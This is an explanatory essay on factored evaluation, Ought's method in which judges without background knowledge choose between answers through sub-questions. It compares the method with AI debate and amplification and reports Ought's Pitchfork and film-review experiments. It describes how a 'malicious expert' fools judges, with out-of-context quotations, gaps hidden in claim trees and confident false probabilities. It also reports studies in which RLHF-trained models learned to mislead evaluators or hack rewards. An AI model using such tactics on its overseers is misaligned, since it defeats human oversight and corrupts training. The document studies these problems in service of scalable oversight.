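# Factored evaluation: can a judge without background knowledge pick the better of two answers by asking sub-questions?

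## What is the judge asked to do, and why is it hard?

Factored evaluation is a method for choosing between two answers when the judge knows too little to tell which is better. The judge asks easier questions that bear on the choice. Each of these also gets competing replies, and the judge chooses between them in the same way, until the questions are simple enough to judge directly. Ought, a research non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, began testing the method with human participants in March 2019. Ought wanted a way to get honest work from AI systems whose answers people cannot check, though people face the same problem with any expert they hire.

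Stuhlmüller explained the idea in a talk that year with a question about laser eye surgery. In the written version, Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, someone who wears glasses asks two experts whether to have the operation. One advises against it because "the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits." The other is in favour because over ten years the operation will save enough money and time to repay its cost. Both answers are sensible, and the person asking doesn't know enough about the operation or the experts to say which expert has earned the fee.

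Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much, because a claim about the next ten years takes ten years to test, and even then the patient never learns how life with glasses would have gone. Checking the experts' reasoning is no easier, since people consult experts because experts know things they don't. Ought contrasts this with a game of Go, where anyone can count the territory at the end and name the winner. The talk also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the experts care only about the score the asker gives their answers. This score might be money for a human expert, and would be a reward signal in training for an AI system.

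The judge is the person who must choose between the answers, and the experts are the people or models who supply them. The root question is the one the judge ultimately has to settle, here whether to have the surgery. A sub-question is any easier question the judge asks to help settle a harder one. In Ought's example, the judge asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. If one expert replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another replies "fraud, cancer risk", the judge can read the posts and see who summarised them better.

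The judge hopes to find a decisive point, a fact or flaw that would show which answer is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which two AI agents disagree over where somebody should go on vacation, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can easily understand these points about passports but had no reason to think of them, and a judge who stops before the second agent's reply will pick Alaska for a reason that doesn't hold.

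### Why there are two answers

The pair of answers comes from how developers train language models. Ought asks its readers to imagine both answers as samples from one model, and the judge's choice as that model's reward. The model answers the same question twice, someone marks the better answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like that one. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers use a second AI model as the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training still relies heavily on ratings from human experts or models when no program can check the answers.

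The judge's choice settles a question and also shapes the model, so a judge who falls for convincing falsehoods will train the model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to score well on stand-ins for human approval, then had evaluators mark answers from before and after the training. In one task, evaluators were given a long passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about the passage correctly. Training barely improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment.

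The programming half of that study shows how this happens without anyone intending it or telling the model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators checked a program by trying two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong, in code that was harder to read. False acceptance rose by 18.3 percentage points. This was partly because the evaluators had limited time, and with an hour for each answer they would presumably have caught more errors.

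The opposite mistake, false rejection (turning down a right answer), does less damage. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejection only withholds reward from good work. Irving and colleagues write: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But a judge who has to pick between one right and one wrong answer makes both mistakes whenever it makes one. The difference in harm matters only when the judge rates a single claim or may say "I can't tell". Ought's experiments always supplied one honest answer, but two samples from a model may both be wrong, and then the judge can at best reward the less bad one.

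### Splitting the task or splitting the check

Ought's experiments before March 2019 were in factored generation, where participants broke a task into easier tasks, handed those to other people and assembled the results. Ought illustrates how this differs from factored evaluation with a request to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, participants have to produce the list, while in factored evaluation they get two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and divide up the work of checking which is better.

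In an update that October, Ought gave four reasons for the switch:

- If experts can already produce good answers, there is little sense in rebuilding their abilities out of small pieces. Ought had machine learning in mind, and wanted to use models that developers had trained in whatever way worked best, provided people could evaluate what came out.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and very little time to verify.
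- Splitting up any interesting task produced an extremely large tree of smaller tasks. Ought could shrink the tree by letting an expert answer for a whole branch, and by letting an adversary choose which branches to open in search of a place where the splitting fails. But that arrangement is already close to factored evaluation.
- Demonstrations of good work are not enough to train a model that can't copy them exactly. Such a model needs to know which of its imperfect attempts is better, and a demonstration doesn't contain that information. A choice between two answers does.

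The Sudoku argument is weaker than it first seems. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku because the rules are short and everybody agrees on them, but there are no such rules for deciding who should have eye surgery. For such questions, checking an answer looks about as hard as giving one, which is why the problem arose. Ought claimed only that evaluation is easier "in many cases". Factored evaluation is an attempt to use sub-questions to extend that advantage to cases where it isn't obvious. The argument about size weakened too, because Ought soon found that its evaluation trees also grew very large. The argument about training seems to me the most durable of the four, since it concerns what kind of signal a model can learn from and doesn't depend on how easy checking is.

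Factored evaluation is closely related to two methods that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one of them, iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by putting sub-questions to several copies of an AI model. The model then learns to give the combined answer on its own, which makes its copies better helpers for the next round. Christiano and colleagues trained their model by imitation but noted that the person and the copies together could define a reward instead, and Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively that variant.

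In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. A debate judge usually reads the whole exchange first, whereas each judge in factored evaluation sees only one step of the argument (Ought, 2020). Ought's experiments are closer to debate than to amplification in who answers the sub-questions. Amplification sends each sub-question to an independent copy of the model, which has no stake in the root question, but Ought's judges had to ask the same kind of rival experts who had given the original answers.

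### A missing document or a missing skill

Judges can know less than experts in different ways. One is an information gap, where the judge lacks a document that the experts have but could understand it. In his talk, Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with an example of this kind, Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The root question was whether the plan could have worked. One answer was that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other was that the plan might have succeeded if military commanders had not opposed it. The experts had read the Wikipedia article and the judge had not. Both answers are plausible to somebody who has never heard of the project, but that person could easily choose between them after a quarter of an hour with the article.

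A skill gap is different, because the judge has all the material but can't assess it. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who must check a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One agent says a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge can turn to every page they mention and still not understand most of the words.

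Results on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, suggest that access to information may help little with this. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-specialists chose the right answer from four options only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted use of the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed.

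Ought began with information gaps because they are easy to create by hiding a text from the judge. It meant to widen the gap in stages, giving the experts whole books, then all of Google, and finally bringing in experts whose concepts no judge could master in a reasonable time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object to relying on hidden texts alone. They call such a judge artificially limited, and expect the lasting gap between people and far more capable AI to include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Their tests therefore include GPQA questions in two forms, one with an explanatory article that only the experts can see and one with no article.

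Some experiments fall in between. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. They used a strong AI model to argue both sides and hid no source text from the judges. The judges lacked expertise, but they also lacked plain facts that a good encyclopaedia could have supplied.

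The distinction affects how much sub-questions can help a judge. In Ought's reading experiments, the experts could not lie about quotations from the text, so the right sub-question could show the judge the decisive sentence, which the judge would understand. A judge with a skill gap may read such a sentence without recognising that it is decisive. Success with hidden articles is therefore fairly weak evidence that factored evaluation would work with physics experts and a judge who knows no physics, a case Stuhlmüller named as a later goal.

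### What "reliably" has to mean

Ought requires the judge to select the honest answer consistently, even against a malicious expert who is very strong or has many advantages. In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown that judges could do this. In its experiments, one expert had instructions to be as accurate and honest as possible, while the other had to trick the judge with an answer that sounded plausible but that anyone who had read the whole article would clearly see was wrong. The malicious expert stands for a model that optimizes only for its score, in a situation where deception happens to raise that score, so the setup doesn't assume that AI models are malicious by nature.

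Suppose a judge picks the right answer 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a real improvement for a person deciding about eye surgery, but it may be of very little use for training, because the judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. They will tend to cluster around certain kinds of false answer, and a model rewarded when the judge picks its answer will start to give those kinds more often.

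Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this drift in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the only judge and no access to the true answers during training. The reward kept rising, while the proportion of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. The judge stayed the same, but its verdicts agreed less and less with the truth as the answers changed. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the model it is judging, and a good score against weak or accidental errors doesn't predict the score against a model that has had thousands of attempts to find out what the judge will accept. Adding a trained critic to argue against each solution slowed the decline considerably. The paper warns that people supervising slightly superhuman AI could face a similar problem.

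Testing for reliability also requires knowing which answer was right, and Ought chose reading questions partly because they have right answers. Many of the questions it ultimately cared about have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Even after the researchers discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs with strongly confident labels, estimated human agreement was 77%. The best AI model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. When a judge disagrees with the majority on such a pair, nobody can be sure whether the judge made a mistake or noticed something the others missed.

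## How are sub-questions supposed to reveal the better answer?

Ought's reading experiments of 2019, with one honest and one malicious expert, followed these steps:

1. The judge sees the root question and two answers, one from each expert.
2. A judge who can already tell which answer is better picks it, and the game ends. Otherwise the judge asks a sub-question.
3. Both experts reply to the sub-question.
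4. A different person judges those two replies by the same method, asking further sub-questions if necessary.
5. The winning reply goes back to the judge who asked.
6. That judge asks another sub-question or chooses an answer. Each judge may ask at most six.

Ought let each judge read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, so the experts couldn't settle the question by pasting in the whole text. The experts could claim anything about the text, but their quotations had to be genuine. The game ends only if a judge picks an answer without asking another sub-question.

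### An aircraft carrier made of ice

In the Project Habakkuk example, the pessimistic answer was that the plan had fundamental problems, and the optimistic answer was that it could have worked if the military commanders had not opposed it.

In Stuhlmüller's demonstration, the judge first asks for the best argument for one of the answers. The reply, which supports the optimistic answer, is that the television series *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. One expert says that it is strong, and the other says that some claims refute it.

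A new judge can't choose between those two replies, so this judge asks two more questions about the claim that the presenters built a small boat but didn't think the material would work at scale. The first is whether the claim, if true, refutes the argument, and the reply is yes. The second is whether the claim is true, and both experts answer by quoting the article. One quotation is about the presenters finding pykrete bulletproof, and the other is about the small boat they built and their doubts that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. Stuhlmüller calls this an easy choice, and it is, because being bulletproof has nothing to do with scale.

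The demonstration stopped there, but each judge's result would then go to the judge of the question above. The presenters did have doubts about scale, so the *MythBusters* argument is weak. That argument was the best support for the optimistic answer, so the judge of the root question would pick the pessimistic one. The process took four sub-questions and five judges, none of whom read the article.

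### The argument by induction

Stuhlmüller described the idea as bootstrapping, in which good incentives on small questions make possible good incentives on larger ones. This is an argument by induction. A question is level 0 if a judge can choose between two replies to it without help. "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts on laser eye surgery discuss?" is level 0 because the judge can read the posts.

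Ought gives "What factors should I consider?" as a slightly harder question, at level 1. A judge who sees the replies "fraud, mutations" and "appearance, effectiveness" may not know which list is better, but could tell after learning which factors come up in the Reddit posts and in the latest clinical trial. The question of whether to have the surgery is at a higher level because it depends on the right factors and on how surgery and glasses compare on each.

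In general, a question is level *n* + 1 if a judge can choose correctly after getting correct replies to some questions of level *n* or below. Suppose judges always choose correctly up to level *n*. A judge with a question of level *n* + 1 can then ask the necessary sub-questions, get correct replies, and choose correctly. Judges choose correctly at level 0 by definition, so they choose correctly at level 1, then at level 2, and so on up to the root question. The experts' incentives to reply truthfully also build up level by level, starting with easy questions. If false replies to those always lose, an expert who cares only about the score has no reason to give them.

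The logic is sound, but it covers only questions that have a level, and many questions may not. For a question to have one, and for the judges to make use of it, four things must hold at every step on the way up:

- Some sub-question exists whose correct reply would separate the two answers.
- Somebody thinks of it.
- Judges can choose correctly between the replies to it.
- The judge who asked draws the right conclusion from the results.

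The judge also needs a correct answer to choose. Ought's honest expert was supposed to supply it, although only the malicious expert's reward depended on the judge's verdict. When the moderator asked whether the honest expert was rewarded too, Stuhlmüller said that for the moment Ought relied on "participants just doing the right thing."

### How the choice goes wrong

The Project Habakkuk demonstration went smoothly, so using it to illustrate a failure of each condition takes some invention. Suppose the article contained no quotable verdict on the ship, only a long account of rising costs, more refrigeration and a hull that needed more and more steel. A judge could ask about each problem and learn every time that it was serious but manageable. The case against the ship would rest on all the problems together, so no sub-question with a short reply would show which answer was better. Ought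 later had this difficulty with film reviews. A critic can spend two paragraphs on the scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that, and a few short quotations don't convey their combined effect.

A useful sub-question may also go unasked. Suppose the judge asks whether military commanders opposed the plan. If they did, the honest expert has to agree, and the judge now has a confirmed fact that seems to favour the optimistic answer. But commanders can oppose a plan that would have failed anyway, so this fact doesn't show which answer is better. The judge could have used the time to ask the more useful question about scale.

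A judge might ask whether a ship 600 metres long could have stayed frozen in the mid-Atlantic. One expert quotes the capacity of the refrigeration plant, and the other quotes figures on how pykrete sags under load at different temperatures. The question is excellent and both quotations are genuine, but the judge needs some engineering knowledge to tell which reply is better. Further sub-questions would help only if they led to something the judge could follow.

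Even if every reply is correct, the judge can still combine them badly. The television presenters built a small boat but doubted that a carrier was possible. A judge impressed by the boat might dismiss their doubts and pick the optimistic answer. The reasoning in the demonstration was also fairly weak, because it relied on the presenters' doubts rather than an engineering study. An answer can be right even if the best argument given for it is poor.

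A recipe that Stuhlmüller sketched for questions of the form "How does X affect Y?" has the same weakness. The asker finds some Z on the causal path from X to Y, asks how X affects Z and how Z affects Y, and combines the two replies. The result can be wrong even if both replies are correct, because X may also affect Y by another route or a hidden factor may influence both X and Y. Stuhlmüller warned about such confounders when presenting the recipe.

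### What it costs, and a way to pay less

Each judge may ask six sub-questions, and each sub-question has its own judge who may ask six more, so three levels can produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sub-questions. The experts would write 516 replies, and the judges would make 259 decisions, counting the root question. A fourth level would add another 1,296 sub-questions. If a reply takes five minutes to write, the experts would spend 43 hours on three levels, for a question that anyone could settle with fifteen minutes of reading. The Habakkuk demonstration stayed far below this upper limit, but one of Ought's trees ran for over two months without finishing.

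Ought responded with a rule called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and accept each other's replies everywhere else. Over three levels, this leaves three sub-questions in dispute. Even if every judge along the path asks all six sub-questions, the total is only 18 sub-questions.

A single path can be enough because a false answer often depends on several claims, and showing that one of them is false may refute the answer. Debate relies on the same idea. Abram Demski explains in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that a fairly short debate can replace an exponentially large tree because the debaters attack the weakest part of their opponent's claims.

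This method depends heavily on the experts. The honest expert must know where the false answer is weakest and foresee that the path from there ends in something a judge can settle. An honest expert who chose to dispute whether commanders opposed Habakkuk could lose to true quotations at every step. The method also requires that an expert who concedes the other branches has no good objection to them. The malicious expert must agree to the path too, even though their best hope is a path that ends in nothing the judge can settle. And when people who know the text choose the path, a correct verdict gives Ought less evidence about whether judges could have found the path themselves.

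Demski has a related worry about debate. The judge has to accept unchallenged claims about large parts of the tree, which is reasonable only if at least one debater is honest. Demski proposed a scoring rule to encourage honest concessions. A debater who appears to refute the opponent's last argument gains 1 point, the opponent loses 2, and a debater who concedes loses no points.

Suppose a debater who has just lost an exchange considers a dishonest comeback. It earns 1 point immediately, and the debate then stops with probability *p*. If the debate continues, an honest opponent exposes the dishonesty and the debater loses 2 points. The expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. If the debater lost only 1 point when caught, the expected gain would be *p*, and a debater who cared only about points would always try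 the comeback.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticised this reasoning in the comments, and Demski conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. If a dishonest debater can always produce another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest debaters from dishonest ones, and a different penalty won't change that.

### Who thinks of the right question?

The judges in the Habakkuk demonstration needed no knowledge of the project to ask their questions. "What is the best argument?" and "How strong is that argument?" would work for almost any topic. The experts brought up *MythBusters* and the doubts about scale, and the judges only had to ask whether these points were true and whether they mattered. A judge who doesn't know the topic can therefore leave much of the searching to the experts, as long as one of them wants the judge to find the answer.

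In the same comments, Shah distinguished a strong assumption from a weak one. The strong assumption is that a person can take any question and either answer it correctly or break it into sub-questions and combine the replies correctly. The weak assumption is that every correct answer has a tree of sub-questions, possibly found by someone else, in which a person can verify the replies at the bottom and each step up from them. It also requires that the person never approve a wrong answer on the basis of correct replies.

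According to Shah, iterated amplification needs the strong assumption because a person has to think of the sub-questions. Debate needs only the weak one if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree of sub-questions. Factored evaluation needs the strong assumption if the judge thinks up the questions alone. If the judge asks the experts what to look at, the weak assumption is enough, but the experts have to be very good.

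The search is easy for some root questions because the sub-questions follow from a definition. Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from 2022, gives the example "Was this a double-blind study?" Its sub-questions are whether the participants knew which group they were in, whether the researchers knew, and whether there was a placebo. A few steps further down, the question is whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo, which almost anyone can judge. There is no comparable definition of a warship that could have worked.

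Stuhlmüller has admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in an earlier presentation on splitting up problems, because the examples were concrete tasks, such as rough numerical estimates, whose parts are fairly easy to see. To split up problems far beyond their own abilities, the person in charge would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which Stuhlmüller expected to be harder to get right.

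By October 2019, Ought had collected four strategies for judges, all of which rely on the experts to do part of the search. The tricks a malicious expert would use to beat these strategies are partly guesswork, but two of them appeared in Ought's later experiment with film reviews.

Erol Can Akbaba's strategy, Claim Validation, splits each answer into distinct claims. The experts give evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better. The optimistic answer on Habakkuk claims both that commanders opposed the ship and that nothing else would have stopped it. Once these claims are separated, the judge can see that evidence for the first does not support the second.

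A malicious expert can respond with quotations that look convincing out of context. In the film-review experiment, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, supported by the critic's remarks about "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The critic meant immature adults, at least one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review. A rival expert had to answer with short quotations from the text, and Ought found it hard to fit this evidence into one. Ought suggested letting rebuttals include explanations too, which would help here but would also make it easier for a malicious expert to explain away evidence.

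In Malicious Credences, which Liam Donovan devised, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of the answers are likely to mislead. The experts also supply the evidence that should help the judge most. The honest expert can use this to point directly at the trick, but the malicious expert can report 95% confidence in the false answer and warn the judge against the sentence about scale. Stated probabilities are useful when forecasters are penalized for bad forecasts. Here the malicious expert's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so a confident lie is penalized only if the judge sees through it.

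Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed a strategy called "What procedure should I use?", in which the judge always asks the experts how to choose between the answers and then follows their advice. This makes good use of expertise, since a physicist knows much better than a layperson how to settle a dispute in physics. But it also lets a malicious expert propose the test. On Habakkuk, the expert might suggest checking whether anyone has ever built a working boat from pykrete. The test sounds reasonable, and the optimistic answer wins because someone has. The honest expert will propose a better test, but the judge must then choose between the two tests, and the strategy requires asking the experts for a procedure to make that choice too.

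Saunders also devised Factored Justification, and Mati Roy devised the similar Factored Explanation. In both, the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before any checking starts. Ought's film-review experiment used arguments of this kind, called claim trees, with a main claim at the top, subclaims beneath it and quotations as evidence. Because the experts have committed to the whole argument, they can't change it when a judge finds a weak point.

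The malicious expert can choose where to put the weak point, and the gap between a claim and its subclaims is a good place to hide it. One false claim about a film review was that the critic was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the critic emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. The critic was actually excited by the film's artistic take on history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the rebutting expert couldn't point to it, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation showed what the argument had left out. In a long enough argument, the honest expert may not find the flaw either.

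Ought doubted that any of the four strategies was sufficient on its own. Combining them would stop some of these tricks. For example, an expert who had already committed to a full argument would find it harder to tailor a procedure to it. But all four strategies still require the judge to recognise a good objection and the honest expert to put it in a form the judge can use.

### "Have you ever seen an actual company?"

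John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this line of work is a dead end. *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) argues that people are bad at dividing intellectual work into small pieces, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows this. Supporters of these methods reply that members of a real bureaucracy pursue their own interests, while the helpers in an AI system would all be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are also trying to help, and that bureaucracies work badly largely because coordination is hard.

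The closest example to a judge with two experts is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants but doesn't know the law, and has to work with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would end up with a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries and could make plenty of money by solving it, but nobody has found a good general solution. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth added that the whole scheme fails if there is even one sub-problem that nobody can split.

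I think this is a stronger objection to factored generation than to factored evaluation. An owner who has two finished drafts, and two rival lawyers pointing out flaws in each other's work, has an easier task than an owner who must help write a draft. But the owner still has to recognise which flaws matter to the business, and may never mention the fact that would have told the lawyers where to look. In terms of the induction argument, Wentworth denies that people usually find the right sub-question and combine the results correctly, and the contract example supports him fairly well.

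Wentworth's experimental evidence is less relevant because it came from a test of producing solutions in pieces. In that test, a relay run by Ought, each person worked on a programming problem for a few minutes and then passed their notes on. A participant reported that the notes were mostly useless and that one person would eventually solve the whole problem. Ought had since moved to splitting up the evaluation instead.

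Stuhlmüller's reply, in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, criticized Wentworth's choice to write a rant, and their exchange did not address the objection itself. Stuhlmüller wrote that an unreflective rant deliberately takes a "one-sided, probably somewhat mistaken position" and leaves other people to correct the errors and work out a more coherent view. Stuhlmüller guessed that it would be more cooperative for Wentworth to work out a considered view first. Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought the rant was still worthwhile, because it let people discuss the underlying intuitions directly and took far less time to write.

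Shah responded that copies of one AI model would have less politics among them than a group of people, and that a careful working method would only have to be designed once, because every copy could use it. The point about politics offers little support for factored evaluation, where one of the experts may be trying to win with a false answer. Wentworth accepted the point about working methods, but replied that if so much depends on them, testing them on people should be a high priority, and credited Ought with having done some of this.

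In the question-and-answer session soon afterwards, Ought said that choosing a suitable task for those tests had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better.

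## What happened when people tried it?

Ought first tried factored evaluation on album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. The judge, limited to 650 characters and six questions, read replies from one honest and one malicious expert and had to work out what the reviewer thought of the album. The experts could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it, but the judge could not trust anything else they wrote.

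By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on the experiments, for a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought reported that it hadn't "yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably" on these reviews. It didn't report how often judges picked the honest answer, though that figure might have meant little. Around the time of the switch to factored evaluation, Stuhlmüller wrote that the experiments so far were meant to get feedback on the setup rather than to gather data, and that they had been changing a lot from week to week.

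Some games also went on too long to produce a result. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 sub-questions over more than two months, but no judge chose an answer to the root question, which was about a review that takes a few minutes to read. The rules allowed up to 258 sub-questions over three levels, so the game became unmanageable long before it reached its full size. Ought needed finished trees to learn whether a strategy led to the right answer, so it introduced Most Interesting Branch, a rule that experts dispute only one path.

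Participants also struggled to find good questions. Ought had set the experiment up as a game, expecting that people who wanted to win and got feedback would work out what to ask. They found some interesting tactics, but many suited only the rules of the game and Pitchfork reviews. For example, a judge might learn that reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last paragraph and ask for a quotation from there, which wouldn't help with a question about eye surgery. Ought's staff also found it difficult to devise strategies, and concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

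This result is discouraging for the argument by induction, which depends on somebody thinking of a sub-question that separates the two answers. Dozens of motivated people played for months without finding a general way to do this. However, they were amateurs at an unfamiliar game, and people have taken much longer than that to learn how to cross-examine a witness.

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text and picked the wrong answer. Ought planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote, so that one person's mistake would never let a malicious expert win. Voting helps against mistakes that judges make separately, but not against a trick that fools most of them.

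Ought then decided to test the method in smaller pieces. Staff would design the strategies, and participants would try them on single-layer trees before larger ones.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a report on a much more controlled experiment. An expert wrote out a complete argument in advance as a claim tree. Instead of asking questions, as earlier judges had, each judge checked one step of the argument without seeing the others.

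The expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for it using subclaims and quotations from the review. A different expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations, each chosen to undermine a particular step of the argument.

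Ought prepared each argument in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw the main claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the main claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the main claim and the quotations. Some judges saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Other judges saw the main claim, all its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if every subclaim was true.

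The false claim about a film banned in China, for instance, had four subclaims. At depth 2, its tree had five steps, four from quotations to subclaims and one from the subclaims to the main claim. The average tree had 4.2 steps.

Ought combined the results with a weakest-link rule, accepting the main claim only if every step in the tree passed. At least four judges rated each step from 0% to 100%, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their ratings reached a threshold. If four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail at any threshold above that. A low percentile gives the more sceptical judges more influence.

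This rule makes it hard for any claim to pass, which fits Ought's priorities. Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, and then about recall, the share of true claims that were accepted. Accuracy is the share of all claims that were classified correctly.

The experts made 51 claim trees about 51 reviews. Every step had at least four ratings in 49 of the trees, of which 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on those 49 trees: 826 on bare claims, 344 on the depth-1 arguments, and 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

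### How often the judges were right

Judges who saw only the claims couldn't tell which were true. The median rating was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when Ought made participants choose, they were right on 20 of the 51. Random guessing would do that badly or worse about 8% of the time, so the result is consistent with guessing. It also shows that the false claims didn't sound odd enough to be recognized, so any success at depths 1 and 2 had to come from the evidence.

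These are the results that Ought reported for the three versions:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges saw | Claim only | Claim and quotations | One step of the tree |
| Trees counted | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
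| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold used | 59% | 69% | 23% |

In the depth-2 column, only one of the 25 false claims was accepted, which looks quite good if false acceptance is the main concern. But 14 of the 24 true claims were also rejected. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

A more serious problem with these figures is that Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. For each depth separately, it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. A search like this can produce high precision by chance. In the depth-0 column, judges who had seen no evidence have perfect precision, because only two claims passed at the chosen settings and both happened to be true. Ought had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work,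 but decided that the setup had changed too much for it to be useful.

The search also produced very different rules for the two versions with evidence, a difference that would have been hard to predict. At depth 1, a claim passed if roughly seven in ten judges gave it more than 69%. Depth 2, which adds a layer of subclaims, used the 1st percentile. That is practically the lowest rating, so a step failed if even one judge rated it well below 23%. An average depth-2 tree received about 32 ratings, and a single very low one could make the whole claim fail.

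Ought was open about this sensitivity and reported three other settings:

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Raising the threshold from 23% to 29% loses only one true claim, so the best result doesn't depend entirely on one exact setting. The middle row's settings are probably closest to what a sensible person would have picked beforehand. They accept 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With the last row's settings, accuracy falls to 0.55, the same as for judges who saw only the claims.

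The data does seem to contain some signal. Ought also looked at the weakest step in each tree, using the 25th percentile of its ratings. That step scored below 25% in nine of the trees with false claims and in only one of the trees with true claims. The cut-off is again somewhat arbitrary, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nine to one. Ought concluded that judges working this way could tell some valid arguments from some invalid ones, and the evidence supports that limited conclusion.

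Ought's experiment doesn't support the idea that dividing an argument further makes it easier to judge. The work is really split only at depth 2, because at depth 1 every judge sees the whole of a very short argument. Judges were correct 33 times out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought said that these results didn't show whether the two differed significantly. Even with settings fixed in advance, 34 out of 49 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 55% and 80%.

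Two features of the design should have favoured depth 2. Ought had told the experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Judges who rated the step from subclaims to main claim could also read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges got 200 characters of quotations on each side. Some of the extra text was standard wording that added no information, so the real advantage was smaller. Still, these features make it harder to dismiss the lack of a clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2.

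### The judges disagreed with each other

Ought had expected that combining several ratings would smooth out the occasional mistake, but judges disagreed widely about the same step, even when given the same quotations. One might find a subclaim nearly certain and another very doubtful. This disagreement is the main reason the choice of percentile matters so much. If judges mostly agreed, the 1st and 50th percentiles would be close together.

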